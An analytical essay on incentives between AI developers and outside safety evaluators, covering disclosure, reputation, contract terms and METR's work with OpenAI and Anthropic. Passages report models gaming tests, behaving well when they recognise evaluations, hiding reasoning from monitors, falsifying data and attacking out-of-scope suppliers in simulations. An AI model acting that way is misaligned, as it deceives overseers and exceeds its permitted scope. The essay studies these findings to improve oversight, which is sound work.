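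Critics offered two explanations for the improvement other than a safer model. Astra may have recognised the tests and behaved well because it expected to be caught, or OpenAI may have trained away particular bad behaviours without changing the tendencies behind them. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that misbehaviour fell to zero in tests resembling the Hugging Face incident but fell less in more realistic settings.

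OpenAI's head of alignment, Kai Chen, replied in comments reproduced in the essay *GPT-6 Astra* that the gains came from general techniques the company had been developing long before the incident. The test with the automated reviewer partly supports this reply, because OpenAI built it after Astra's training had ended.

The coding simulation is stronger evidence of real improvement. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. But in tasks where neither model's reasoning showed this, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This comparison can't rule out awareness that Astra kept out of its written reasoning. The monitor that assigned the flags also relied on that reasoning, which Astra is better than Sol at controlling.

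The outside evaluations were inconclusive. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs of one test, compared with 36% for Sol. But Apollo did not consider the low rate substantial evidence either way, because it had only three days and saw frequent signs that Astra knew it was being tested. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked out-of-scope software suppliers in 60 of 499 simulated runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. These attacks are also hard to interpret, because Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated.

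Isaac King objected that the critics would have treated any result as bad news. That would be irrational, because if one result makes an evaluator more worried, another possible result must make the evaluator less worried. *GPT-6 Astra* answers that a fall in misbehaviour of up to about 50% to 75% would have been good news, and that larger falls should raise suspicion.

This can be a consistent position. Suppose real improvement and better concealment are equally likely explanations for a fall in visible misbehaviour. Real improvement halves it 60% of the time and nearly eliminates it 20% of the time, while concealment halves it 20% of the time and nearly eliminates it 60% of the time. Halving then raises the chance of real improvement to 75%, and near-elimination lowers it to 25%. This result depends on real improvement rarely bringing misbehaviour close to zero, which is plausible for a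 broad range of office tasks but less so for a simple rule such as not retrying a blocked action. A fixed cut-off of 75% for every test would therefore be too crude.

### What developers gain from admitting misbehaviour

If evaluators treat admissions as reassuring, developers have more reason to monitor their models and report what they find. But a developer could report small problems to look honest while hiding a serious one.

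Rewarding developers for reporting minor incidents can make those reports less informative, because developers with something to hide may start making them more often. Suppose half of developers are candid and half are hiding something serious. If candid developers report minor incidents 90% of the time and the others do so 20% of the time, a report raises the probability that a developer is candid from 50% to 82%. If the others start reporting 60% of the time, the same report raises it to only 60%.

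When evaluators are suspicious of clean records, a developer that has really fixed its model may look worse than one that has left some harmless faults in place. Developers are unlikely to keep serious faults for this reason, because those faults cause trouble with customers and regulators, but they might put less effort into removing minor ones.

Evaluators can reduce both problems by testing the monitoring directly. For example, an evaluator could plant misbehaviour in the developer's systems and count how much of it the monitors catch. If this shows that the developer detects 90% of misbehaving models, the chance that the new model in the earlier example is safe rises from 30% to 81% after a clean record. The evaluator has to choose the planted cases itself, because the developer could choose easy ones. Even then, a model may hide its misbehaviour in ways the evaluator did not think to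 try.

### Warnings between rival developers

Most disclosure models assume the developer wants to look safe. A developer that wants a rival to slow down may instead want to make AI look dangerous. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, studies two competing labs in this position. Each lab has a private early warning system and decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other lab.

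According to the paper, the labs can fall into a "hysteresis trap". Hysteresis is the tendency of a system to stay in its old state after conditions have changed. Each lab fears losing its place in the race, so it sets too high a threshold of risk for taking action. Even compelling warnings then fail to trigger joint action.

The paper also finds that selective disclosure meant to make a warning look more severe can undermine trust in shared evidence. Suppose, for example, that a rival puts the chance of a serious danger at 20% and will fund a safety project if its estimate reaches 50%. A warning test sounds an alarm 60% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. An alarm from a single test raises the rival's estimate to 60%, so it funds the project.

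Now suppose the rival knows that the other lab could have run the test five times and reported only a run that raised an alarm. Five runs have a 99% chance of producing at least one alarm if the danger is real, and a 41% chance if it isn't. The rival's estimate that the danger is real therefore rises to only 38%, and the rival does nothing. As with secretly repeated safety tests, this suspicion hurts honest labs too, so exaggeration makes real warnings less effective.

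According to the paper, a warning is most credible when rivals are close to verifying the evidence themselves. In the example, a rival that ran the test independently and also got an alarm would raise its estimate from 38% to 78%. When a lab can't share its model with a competitor, an evaluator trusted by both labs might be able to run the test for them. The paper also provides a simplified way to score early warnings, based on a published safety case about scheming, in which an AI model secretly pursues its own goals.

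A warning that every developer believes may still not slow a race between them, because better evidence can correct a rival's beliefs without removing the advantage of finishing first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes almost everything. It finds that even a limited disaster would change little unless it also changed what the competitors stood to gain or lose. Such a disaster could speed up the race if each developer believed itself more likely than its rival to build the technology safely. The paper argues that a disaster would have to be severe enough to lead to liability rules or agreements to share the winnings before it changed the race.

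### Too much trust and too much suspicion

An evaluator can be sceptical of silence, of the evidence it sees, or of both. These attitudes affect disclosure differently.

In the earlier example, scores are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and disclosing lowers the developer's payoff by 0.1. A trusting evaluator assumes a silent developer is average, with a score of 0.5, so only developers with scores above 0.6 disclose. Silent developers actually average 0.3, so the evaluator overrates them by 0.2 on average. An evaluator that interprets silence correctly assigns silent developers a score of 0.1, and developers with scores above 0.2 disclose.

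Suppose the evaluator treats silence as a score of 0 and gives only one-fifth credit for the evidence it sees. If a developer proves a score of 0.8, the evaluator will estimate the score at 0.16.

| Evaluator's estimate after silence | Credit for disclosed scores | Developers that disclose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Full | 40% |
| 0.1 | Full | 80% |
| 0 | Full | 90% |
| 0 | One half | 80% |
| 0 | One fifth | 50% |
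| 0 | One tenth or less | None |

Judging silence harshly increases disclosure as long as good evidence still improves the evaluator's opinion. If no evidence can improve that opinion enough to make disclosure worthwhile, even the safest developer stays silent. The evaluator may then take the silence as confirmation that it was right to be suspicious.

Some distrust of the evidence is justified, because a test that a model can recognise is weaker evidence. An evaluator can keep that distrust from discouraging disclosure by stating in advance what would change its mind. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who doubted the Astra results, called for independent assessment of whether training had solved the underlying problem or only hidden it. An evaluator could make that request more specific, for example by asking to see the training methods and to run new tests that the developer had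 not seen. It could also say before the tests which results it would accept as good news.

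## Reputation and dependence over repeated evaluations

The same few developers and evaluators deal with each other on almost every major model. A developer that hides a bad result risks losing the benefits of later evaluations, and an evaluator that publishes a harsh report risks losing access to later models. Economists study such relationships as repeated games, in which the prospect of future dealings can give both sides a reason to keep promises that no contract covers.

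### When honesty pays

Suppose a developer has found a bad result. Hiding it gains the developer g now, perhaps through an earlier launch. Its relationship with the evaluator is worth v in each later period, because the evaluator gives useful advice and writes reports that the public believes. The evaluator discovers the concealment with probability d, and if it does, it ends the relationship for good.

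The developer gives the next period a weight of δ, a number between 0 and 1. The period after that gets a weight of δ², and so on, so the future relationship is worth:

δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv / (1 − δ)

A developer that hides the result loses this amount with probability d. Honesty is at least as profitable when:

g ≤ dδv / (1 − δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ g / (g + dv)

The table shows what this requires when hiding the result is worth three times as much as one period of the relationship (g = 3, v = 1).

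| Chance of detection (d) | Lowest δ at which honesty pays | Value the future relationship must have |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.75 | 3 |
| 50% | 0.86 | 6 |
| 25% | 0.92 | 12 |
| 10% | 0.97 | 30 |

A hidden result may come out years later, because logs survive and staff remember. If the 25% chance of discovery recurs in every later period, the required δ falls from 0.92 to 0.82. Rules that make developers keep records can therefore encourage honesty even if nobody inspects the records right away.

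The evaluator also has to carry out its threat. Once it has caught the developer, both sides may gain from resuming cooperation, and a developer that expects forgiveness has less to fear. At a δ of 0.9 and with certain detection, the developer loses 2.4 from a three-period break, too little to deter a concealment worth 3. It loses 3.1 from a four-period break, which is just enough.

Relationships can also end for other reasons. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) finds that fear of the relationship ending permanently can remove the incentive to build a reputation, even for a very patient player. If each evaluation had a 20% chance of being the last, perhaps because the evaluator might run out of money, δ could not exceed 0.8 however patient the developer was. In the example, honesty would then be in the developer's interest if detection were certain, but not if it were 50% likely.

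### How a developer builds and spends a reputation

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies people who must decide whether to trust a partner with uncertain motives. The partner becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. In some situations, the partner then benefits from exploiting that reputation.

The honesty condition can be used to work out when a purely self-interested developer would do this. With δ at 0.9, v at 1 and a 50% chance of detection, the expected loss from concealment is 4.5. The developer therefore reports a bad result if hiding it would gain less than 4.5, and hides it otherwise. It might report ten bad results that would each have gained it between 1 and 4 to hide, then hide one that gains it 6. An evaluator that only counted honest reports would be most confident in the developer just before the concealment.

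An evaluator should consider how tempting it was for the developer to hide each result. A developer that reported a finding even though this delayed its launch has given much stronger evidence of honesty than one that reported a dozen harmless faults.

*Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to people whose private information is imperfect. Honest people are then sometimes wrong too, which makes it harder to tell them from opportunists, so opportunists can mislead the market repeatedly without anyone fully finding them out.

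Suppose an honest developer's safety claims turn out wrong 10% of the time and an opportunist's 20% of the time. An evaluator starts out 80% sure that a developer is honest. It then sees five claims, one of them wrong, which is a typical record for an opportunist. Its confidence falls only to 76%.

### When reputation can replace a binding promise

In the earlier approval example, a developer that could bind itself to a reporting rule won approval 60% of the time, although only 30% of its models were safe. *Persuasion for the Long Run* (Best and Quigley, 2017) shows that concern for future credibility generally can't achieve as much as a binding promise.

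Their example is an online seller whose goods are high quality a third of the time. Each customer buys only if the chance of high quality is at least 50%. With a binding promise, the seller would recommend all the good items and half of the bad ones, and would make a sale two thirds of the time. Without a promise, the seller would recommend every bad item unless future distrust cancelled out the gain. But if it does, the seller profits only from the good items, and earns on average what a completely honest seller would. The developer in the approval example would likewise average 30% instead of 60%.

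Best and Quigley prove that a patient sender can match the results of a binding promise only under two conditions. The audience must later learn the truth without error, and the best policy must always give the same message for the same facts. Publishing every result meets the second condition, but hiding three sevenths of failures does not. Reputation therefore supports full reporting better than the partial reporting a developer might prefer.

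The first condition is hard to meet in AI safety because people may never find out whether an AI model was dangerous, and an honest developer whose model causes an accident can look like a dishonest one. In the seller example, mistaken reviews lead customers to punish honest sellers. If reviews are right with probability p, an honest seller's average payoff while in good standing is (2p − 1)/(3p). That is 0.33 when reviews are always right, 0.30 when they are 90% accurate and 0.22 when they are 75% accurate.

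Best and Quigley's remedy is a "review aggregator" that publishes only a good or bad rating. It keeps a good rating for a long time and then checks the sender's whole record statistically. If the sender fails the check, the rating turns bad for a fixed period. The audience doesn't know when the next check is due. Because each check covers the whole record, one mistake matters little, but a pattern of false claims still shows up.

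In a comparable case from finance, a 2002 rule made American brokerages publish the overall distribution of their recommendations. "Buy" recommendations then fell from 60% to 42% of the total, and share prices began to respond more strongly to them.

An organisation could similarly compare AI developers' safety claims with later events, but it would need to choose its standard carefully. In the seller example, an aggregator could support the seller's favourite policy, which leaves customers no better off than if they bought nothing.

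These results assume an audience that acts only on its current beliefs, like a stream of new customers. That assumption fits the public better than it fits METR, which can reward and punish a developer over several years. Later work also gives somewhat more reason for optimism about reputation. *Marginal Reputation* (2024) identifies conditions under which a long-lived player does as well as it would with a binding promise, including some cases of persuasion where lying has a small cost.

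### Starting with small exchanges

New partners have no record to rely on. In a summary of his research, the economist Joel Watson explains that wary partners often begin with little at stake because a partner that would not benefit from long-term cooperation may then cheat early, when cheating does little harm. His example is arms treaties, which countries usually agree to in phases.

The risk to a developer may be that an evaluator leaks its secrets. Suppose the developer thinks an evaluator is 60% likely to be trustworthy. Sharing all its secrets at once would gain the developer 9 if the evaluator kept them and lose it 27 if the evaluator leaked them. The expected value of sharing is 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 27 = −5.4, so the developer refuses.

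The developer could instead share secrets worth 3 first and the rest, worth 6, later. If an untrustworthy evaluator leaks the first batch, the developer loses only 9 and stops sharing. The plan's expected value is 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 9 = 1.8, so the developer goes ahead.

Sharing evidence in growing batches fails if an untrustworthy evaluator waits for a larger batch before leaking. An evaluator that values a leak next period half as much as one now has no reason to wait if each batch is at most double the last. Using more stages lets the developer start with a smaller batch. With five batches, each double the last, sharing is worthwhile even if the developer thinks the evaluator is only 10% likely to be trustworthy.

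Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* reaches a similar conclusion for two partners who doubt each other. The stakes generally grow over time, good and bad partners separate quickly, and good partners can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they were at the start.

Laboratory evidence supports starting small, within limits. In *Building rational cooperation on their own* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2018), students played a game twice with the same partner. Each student could keep some tokens or give them to the partner, who received three times as many. The total at stake was fixed, but its division between the two rounds varied. Pairs earned most when about 60% of the stakes came in the second round. Students who could choose the division moved towards this one, and they gained more from it than students whose identical stakes were set by a computer. This suggests that developers and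 evaluators might cooperate better under a gradual plan they agreed themselves than under one imposed on them.

In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR described its first work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots, and said it did not yet have formal arrangements or commitments of access. Small exchanges like these show only how a partner behaves when little is at stake. A partner that plans to exploit the other side later can pass every early test if it expects the stakes to rise quickly.

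### The evaluator's dependence on access

An evaluator with a damaging finding faces a similar calculation. Suppose publishing the finding in full would bring it a credibility gain worth 2, future access to the developer's models is worth 9, and the developer would end access after a harsh report 40% of the time. The expected loss of 3.6 exceeds the gain of 2, so the evaluator has a reason to soften the report. This is true even if the developer never makes a threat, because the evaluator can anticipate losing access.

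A developer's threat to withdraw access is weaker when the evaluator works with several developers. An evaluator with access to four developers can continue most of its work if it loses one. If access to that one developer is worth 3 instead of 9, the expected loss from publishing falls to 1.2 and the evaluator publishes. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. But the protection disappears if the other developers also shut out an evaluator they consider too harsh.

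A developer that can choose among several evaluators has more bargaining power, because it can replace a strict one with a lenient one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore recommends standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. It also recommends waiting periods for people who move between the industry and its auditors.

Independent funding only partly reduces an evaluator's dependence on developers. CNBC (2026) reports that METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. But no donor can give METR access to an unreleased model. Funding matters more for evaluators that developers pay. Anthropic has said it will pay directly for the work of Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, although it thinks funding should eventually come from pooled or government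 sources. A public body with a legal right to inspect models would depend less on developers than a publicly funded one that had to ask them for access.

Outside attention can deter a developer from ending access. If publicity cut the chance of retaliation from 40% to 10%, the evaluator's expected loss would fall from 3.6 to 0.9. This works only if outsiders notice that access has ended. In its confidentiality policy, METR warns staff that even confirming that it lacks access to something can reveal secrets. The policy protects developers' plans but also makes it easier for them to withdraw access quietly.

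Testing a public model without an invitation also carries risks. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models may lose access or face legal threats, and that these risks have led to calls for legal protection. Without that protection, a developer has some power even over evaluators that never asked for its cooperation.

### METR's work with OpenAI in 2025

Three engagements in 2025 show how OpenAI's relationship with METR developed. METR had three weeks to test OpenAI's o3 model before its release in April. According to The Decoder, METR found o3 gaming its tests in about 1–2% of cases. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* quotes METR's caution that it had tested the model quickly, using only simple software to run it as an agent. METR expected more effort to bring out better performance, and said that testing a model's abilities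 before release was not enough to manage the risks.

METR again had three weeks to evaluate GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August, but received more information this time. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that OpenAI shared all the key background information METR requested, along with the model's reasoning in some of the tests. METR used an automated monitor to search 789 runs for signs that GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming and found no clear evidence, but staff who read some of the reasoning found that the model sometimes recognised a test and changed its approach.

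The list of questions that METR sent OpenAI, a new "assurance checklist", covered three assumptions behind METR's conclusions:

- Training had not taught the model to hide information or otherwise made METR's results misleading. OpenAI replied that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to disguise bad intentions in its reasoning.
- The model was not likely to be much better than its predecessors at underperforming on purpose or sabotaging research. OpenAI replied that the abilities METR measured were in line with the increase in computing power used for training.
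- METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's own researchers had seen. OpenAI replied that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting the core results, and of no internal tools that drastically improved the model's performance.

METR could search the model's reasoning for evidence against the first assumption, but it had to take OpenAI's word for the third. A company's statement that it knows of no contrary evidence also depends on whom it asked and how hard they looked. But if a later incident contradicts a specific answer, METR will know that OpenAI misled it or failed to check.

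The public can't make the same comparison. Lucas Sato, a METR employee, said the published report left out details and exact wording from the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI. Sato said these redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone.

METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose the catastrophic risks METR had examined. It said it was much more confident of this than in earlier evaluations because of the information OpenAI provided. But METR pointed out that some of the dangers arise when a company uses a model internally, so if it had found a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed.

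The third engagement concerned gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released two days before GPT-5 and which anyone can download and modify. OpenAI had retrained a version of it to be as dangerous as possible, to see how much harm a malicious user could do. METR reviewed the method but did not test the model. OpenAI gave METR a draft paper, a detailed description of the retraining data, and transcripts from an earlier experiment on another model. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it removed safeguards from the review's scope after an earlier version of the guidelines had included them.

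METR made 17 recommendations and requests, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR's own breakdown counts eight as fully implemented:

| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing out dangerous abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Further information | 3 | 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |

The difference may be METR's request for clear criteria for classifying a model as having "High" capability, which METR considered only partly addressed. OpenAI first described its classification as a holistic process. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biological and chemical risks in advance but did not share them, so METR couldn't check whether the company had applied them. OpenAI at least partly addressed all six recommendations that METR considered most urgent.

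OpenAI also required one material edit to METR's published review. In discussing the request for clear criteria, METR had mentioned differences between the draft and final papers. OpenAI asked METR to remove this because OpenAI considers unpublished drafts confidential. METR's conclusions did not change, but readers lost some evidence of how OpenAI had responded to the criticism.

The three engagements show more sharing but only weak evidence of growing trust. OpenAI gave METR much more background information for GPT-5 than for earlier models. The gpt-oss review was a different kind of task and overlapped too closely with the GPT-5 work to count as a later step. OpenAI also reviewed both of METR's later reports before publication. Trust increased most clearly on METR's side, since METR based part of its confidence on answers it could not check. OpenAI would have given stronger evidence of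 its own trust by sharing its thresholds before the tests or giving up its control over publication.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in autumn 2026. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) sets out the competing accounts.

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research while they investigated the Hugging Face incident. He said the company told him verbally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He said he understood this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for her work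 and had been unable to get it removed.

OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. It said that all three fired researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said its investigation had found more than the employees' public letter described, but did not say what. METR declined to comment to NPR. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute from these statements.

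The dismissals could discourage other staff from talking to evaluators, whichever account is true. Suppose an employee values telling an evaluator something useful at 2 and would lose 100 by being dismissed. The employee speaks if the risk of dismissal seems to be 1%, an expected loss of 1, but stays silent if it seems to be 5%, an expected loss of 5. Employees who don't know which rule their colleagues broke may avoid even conversations that the company allows. CNBC quotes Balesni as saying that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones.

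An evaluator is less likely to learn of a hidden result when staff are afraid to speak. If five employees know about the result and each has a 10% chance of mentioning it, the evaluator has a 41% chance of hearing about it. If fear cuts each employee's chance to 3%, the evaluator's chance falls to 14%. With g at 3 and v at 1, the minimum δ at which honesty is the developer's better choice rises from 0.88 to 0.96. A sensible evaluator would then trust the developer's silence less, even if the developer did not intend to hide anything.

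A developer needs to punish real leaks, since it would otherwise have to share less with evaluators. But punishing them may leave evaluators with fewer informal explanations and more answers from lawyers, which are slower and leave out context that nobody thought to ask for. The developer can limit these side effects by writing down what staff may tell an evaluator and giving written reasons when it dismisses someone.

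Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI said it was still finalising contracts with outside evaluators, and it announced agreements in November. The dismissals did not end OpenAI's cooperation with evaluators, but the agreements don't show how freely its staff now speak.

### Findings that cost more than the relationship

With a discount factor δ of 0.9 and a relationship worth v = 1 per round, a developer loses 9 if the relationship ends. It could lose far more by reporting a result that stops a major release. If hiding such a result is worth 50, the developer does better by reporting it only when δ is at least 0.98, even if detection is certain. If the chance of detection is 25%, δ must be at least 0.995.

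A developer that always hides its most dangerous findings can still have reason to report ordinary ones honestly. Suppose one evaluation in 20 produces a finding worth 50 to hide, the developer always hides it, and the evaluator catches a quarter of these concealments. If being caught ends the relationship, there is about a 1% chance of that happening in each period, and the relationship's future value falls from 9 to 8. The developer will still report ordinary results that are worth up to 2.0 to hide, down from 2.25. The evaluator would get honest answers about almost everything except the most dangerous findings, and this good experience could lead it to trust the developer about those too.

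Penalties from outside the relationship can fill part of the gap. If the discovery of a concealment also costs the developer L in lawsuits and lost customers, honesty pays when:

g ≤ d × (L + δv / (1 − δ))

If hiding a finding is worth 50, L must be at least 191 with a 25% chance of detection, but only 91 with a 50% chance. Better detection reduces the need for penalties so large that a company might be unable to pay them.

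Another approach is to reduce what developers lose by being honest. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says developers will largely have to accept the legal and reputational risks of outside assessment, but describes ways to manage them. Evaluators can sign confidentiality agreements, warn the developer when someone legally demands its information, and ask courts to protect that information. If a developer could report a dangerous finding privately and have time to fix the problem, its loss from reporting honestly might fall from 50 to 4. A 50% chance of losing a relationship worth 9 would then be enough to deter concealment. The public would find out later, which could be dangerous if the model were already in use.

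An evaluator may be more willing to report a finding the more serious it is. If it kept quiet about a catastrophic danger and the public found out, the loss of credibility could hurt it far more than losing access to one developer. But it may not be free to report the finding. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had only an informal understanding that OpenAI would use its right of review to protect secrets and not to approve conclusions about risk. OpenAI respected this, but such understandings are most likely to fail when a finding would hurt the developer more than losing its relationship with the evaluator.

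## Contract terms on access, redaction and publication

METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI about the review of METR's GPT-5.6 Sol report. A contract could have turned that understanding into an enforceable right. But most evaluation contracts bind the developer only in part, so their effect depends on which actions each clause forbids.

### What each clause forbids

| Clause | What the developer gives up | What it can still do |
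|---|---|---|
| Approval of the full text | Nothing, because the clause binds only the evaluator | Block the report or bargain over its conclusions |
| Redaction of any non-public information | Removing criticism based on public facts | Remove any finding based on private evidence |
| Redaction in listed categories only | Removing a finding just because it is unfavourable | Remove evidence that contains a listed secret |
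| Delay up to a set limit | Suppressing the report for good | Release the model before the report appears |
| Notice before publication | Stopping or postponing the report | Point out errors and prepare a reply |
| Evaluator may disclose redactions | Removing material unnoticed | Leave readers unsure what is missing |
| Access for a set period | Ending the evaluation early, unless the contract has an exit clause | Refuse to renew |

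When a developer has the right to approve publication, an evaluator that expects a veto can soften its report in advance. Readers then see a published report and no sign of a dispute, so the absence of vetoes is weak evidence that the right of approval has had no effect.

A right to delay publication can give the developer time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it, but without a time limit it works like a veto. Even a 30-day delay can keep a report from influencing the release of a model that is due out in three weeks. Advance notice gives the developer much less control. In its early 2026 pilot, METR gave companies a week's notice, which let them comment on the report but not postpone it.

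The right to disclose that a report was redacted is most useful when the evaluator can also say how much the missing material matters. Suppose 30% of evaluations find a serious problem, and developers remove it from the report in 80% of those cases. Suppose developers also remove trade secrets from 40% of the remaining reports.

- If evaluators can't disclose redactions, a report that mentions no serious problem still leaves a 26% chance that there was one.
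- If they can, that chance is 46% for a report with a redaction and zero for a report without one.
- If they can also say whether the missing material affected their conclusions, readers can usually tell a hidden problem from a trade secret.

Honest developers benefit from this last right too. Without it, readers would see a 46% chance of a hidden problem behind every trade secret.

A developer's right to end access can weaken all the other clauses. If the developer cuts off access after seeing a critical draft, the evaluator keeps what it has learned but can't run the final checks needed to confirm the finding. The evaluator's right to publish therefore needs to last longer than its access.

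### Public principles and private negotiations

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". It wanted developers and evaluators to agree on scope and access before testing, and to disclose methods and conflicts of interest. OpenAI also said that evaluators should control their findings and that developers should be able to protect sensitive information, but these two principles conflict whenever a finding depends on sensitive information.

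In October Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October the companies still wanted strict editorial control. One person said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

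Neither reply directly contradicts the account of what the companies wanted on 5 October. OpenAI's reply is also compatible with a lot of control, because much of what an evaluator learns inside a company could count as confidential. Reuters saw one contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

The companies also worried that evaluators' staff would take secrets to rivals. One person told Reuters that the talks covered having the developer's employees observe embedded teams and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both could make evaluations less independent. The developer's staff may speak less openly in front of a colleague, and an evaluator that works with only one developer has more to lose from a harsh report.

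Evaluators had demands of their own. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters. METR organised its proposal around three subjects:

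- what a developer's internal incidents reveal, and whether training may suppress evidence of worse behaviour
- whether the developer's AI agents could get away with serious harm
- how much AI is speeding up the developer's own progress

For experiments on unreleased models, METR wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. This goes further than a right to publish, which is of little use if the evaluator hasn't seen any important evidence.

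### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators*. It is developing three tiers of access, and only METR has reached the highest. Six METR employees received company computers and office space, and their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

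In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. The table combines these general terms with details from Mowshowitz and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | Publication |
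|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio (Anthropic, first tier) | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report | Limited to a narrow task | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second-tier evaluators (Anthropic) | Depends on the evaluator | More information than the first tier | No approval needed; evaluators may publicly challenge redactions |
| METR (Anthropic, third tier) | Risks, incidents and company practices | Similar to an employee's, with the exceptions above | No veto; redactions only in narrow, preset categories, which METR may publicly challenge |
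| Apollo Research (OpenAI) | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they can speak to | Two reports; OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR (OpenAI) | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | Versions of the model from that run, with training, test and monitoring records | OpenAI's general terms |
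| Transluce (OpenAI) | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire (OpenAI) | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, but also publishes findings |

Anthropic says an outside evaluator needs expertise, independence, sufficient access and the freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). SecureBio does not yet have that freedom. Anthropic has said it will consider widening SecureBio's access and publication rights after the current review. This plan resembles the gradual approach that suits new partners. Anthropic's other embedded evaluator, Faculty, was still working out its access and reporting terms when Anthropic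 announced the partnership in September.

METR's contract with Anthropic covers the company's practices, while OpenAI's agreements cover selected technical questions. Mowshowitz objects that none of OpenAI's four evaluators will check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task was narrower than METR had proposed, but METR can set its own priorities and choose its own experiments within that task.

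Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has the clearest protection for unfavourable findings, and it lets Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Transluce's agreement is more restrictive because some dangers arise when a developer uses a model internally before release. Its first engagement is also short. An evaluator with a 10% chance each week of finding a given hidden flaw would have a 47% chance of finding it within six weeks and an 83% chance within four months.

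Short agreements also make renewal more important. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow up with an eight-week assessment in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about release decisions. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed to a second, broader assessment of the company's monitoring but have not settled its scope. Both evaluators could therefore lose this follow-up work if OpenAI dislikes their first reports, even if OpenAI never ends an evaluation early.

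### The developers' case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep some information from the public, and a few reasons to keep it from evaluators. Some safety evidence would help attackers, such as by showing which behaviour a company's monitors miss. Customers did not agree to have outsiders read their data. Trade secrets are more valuable to a rival than to most readers. Evaluators might also leak them.

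Contracts can reduce the risk of leaks without denying access. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, binding agreements cover METR's six-person team, and even METR researchers working with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. The arrangement protects Anthropic's secrets while leaving METR free to work with other developers.

The case for secrecy is weaker when an evaluator needs the secret to judge the risk. Anthropic excludes model architecture from what it shares with METR because METR also works with its competitors, although Anthropic says it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic to confirm that its models did not perform unusually large amounts of computation between one visible word and the next. A model that did might reason about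 deceiving its developer without writing that reasoning down, which would make its written reasoning less reassuring. An evaluator that can't see the architecture has to rely on the developer's answer.

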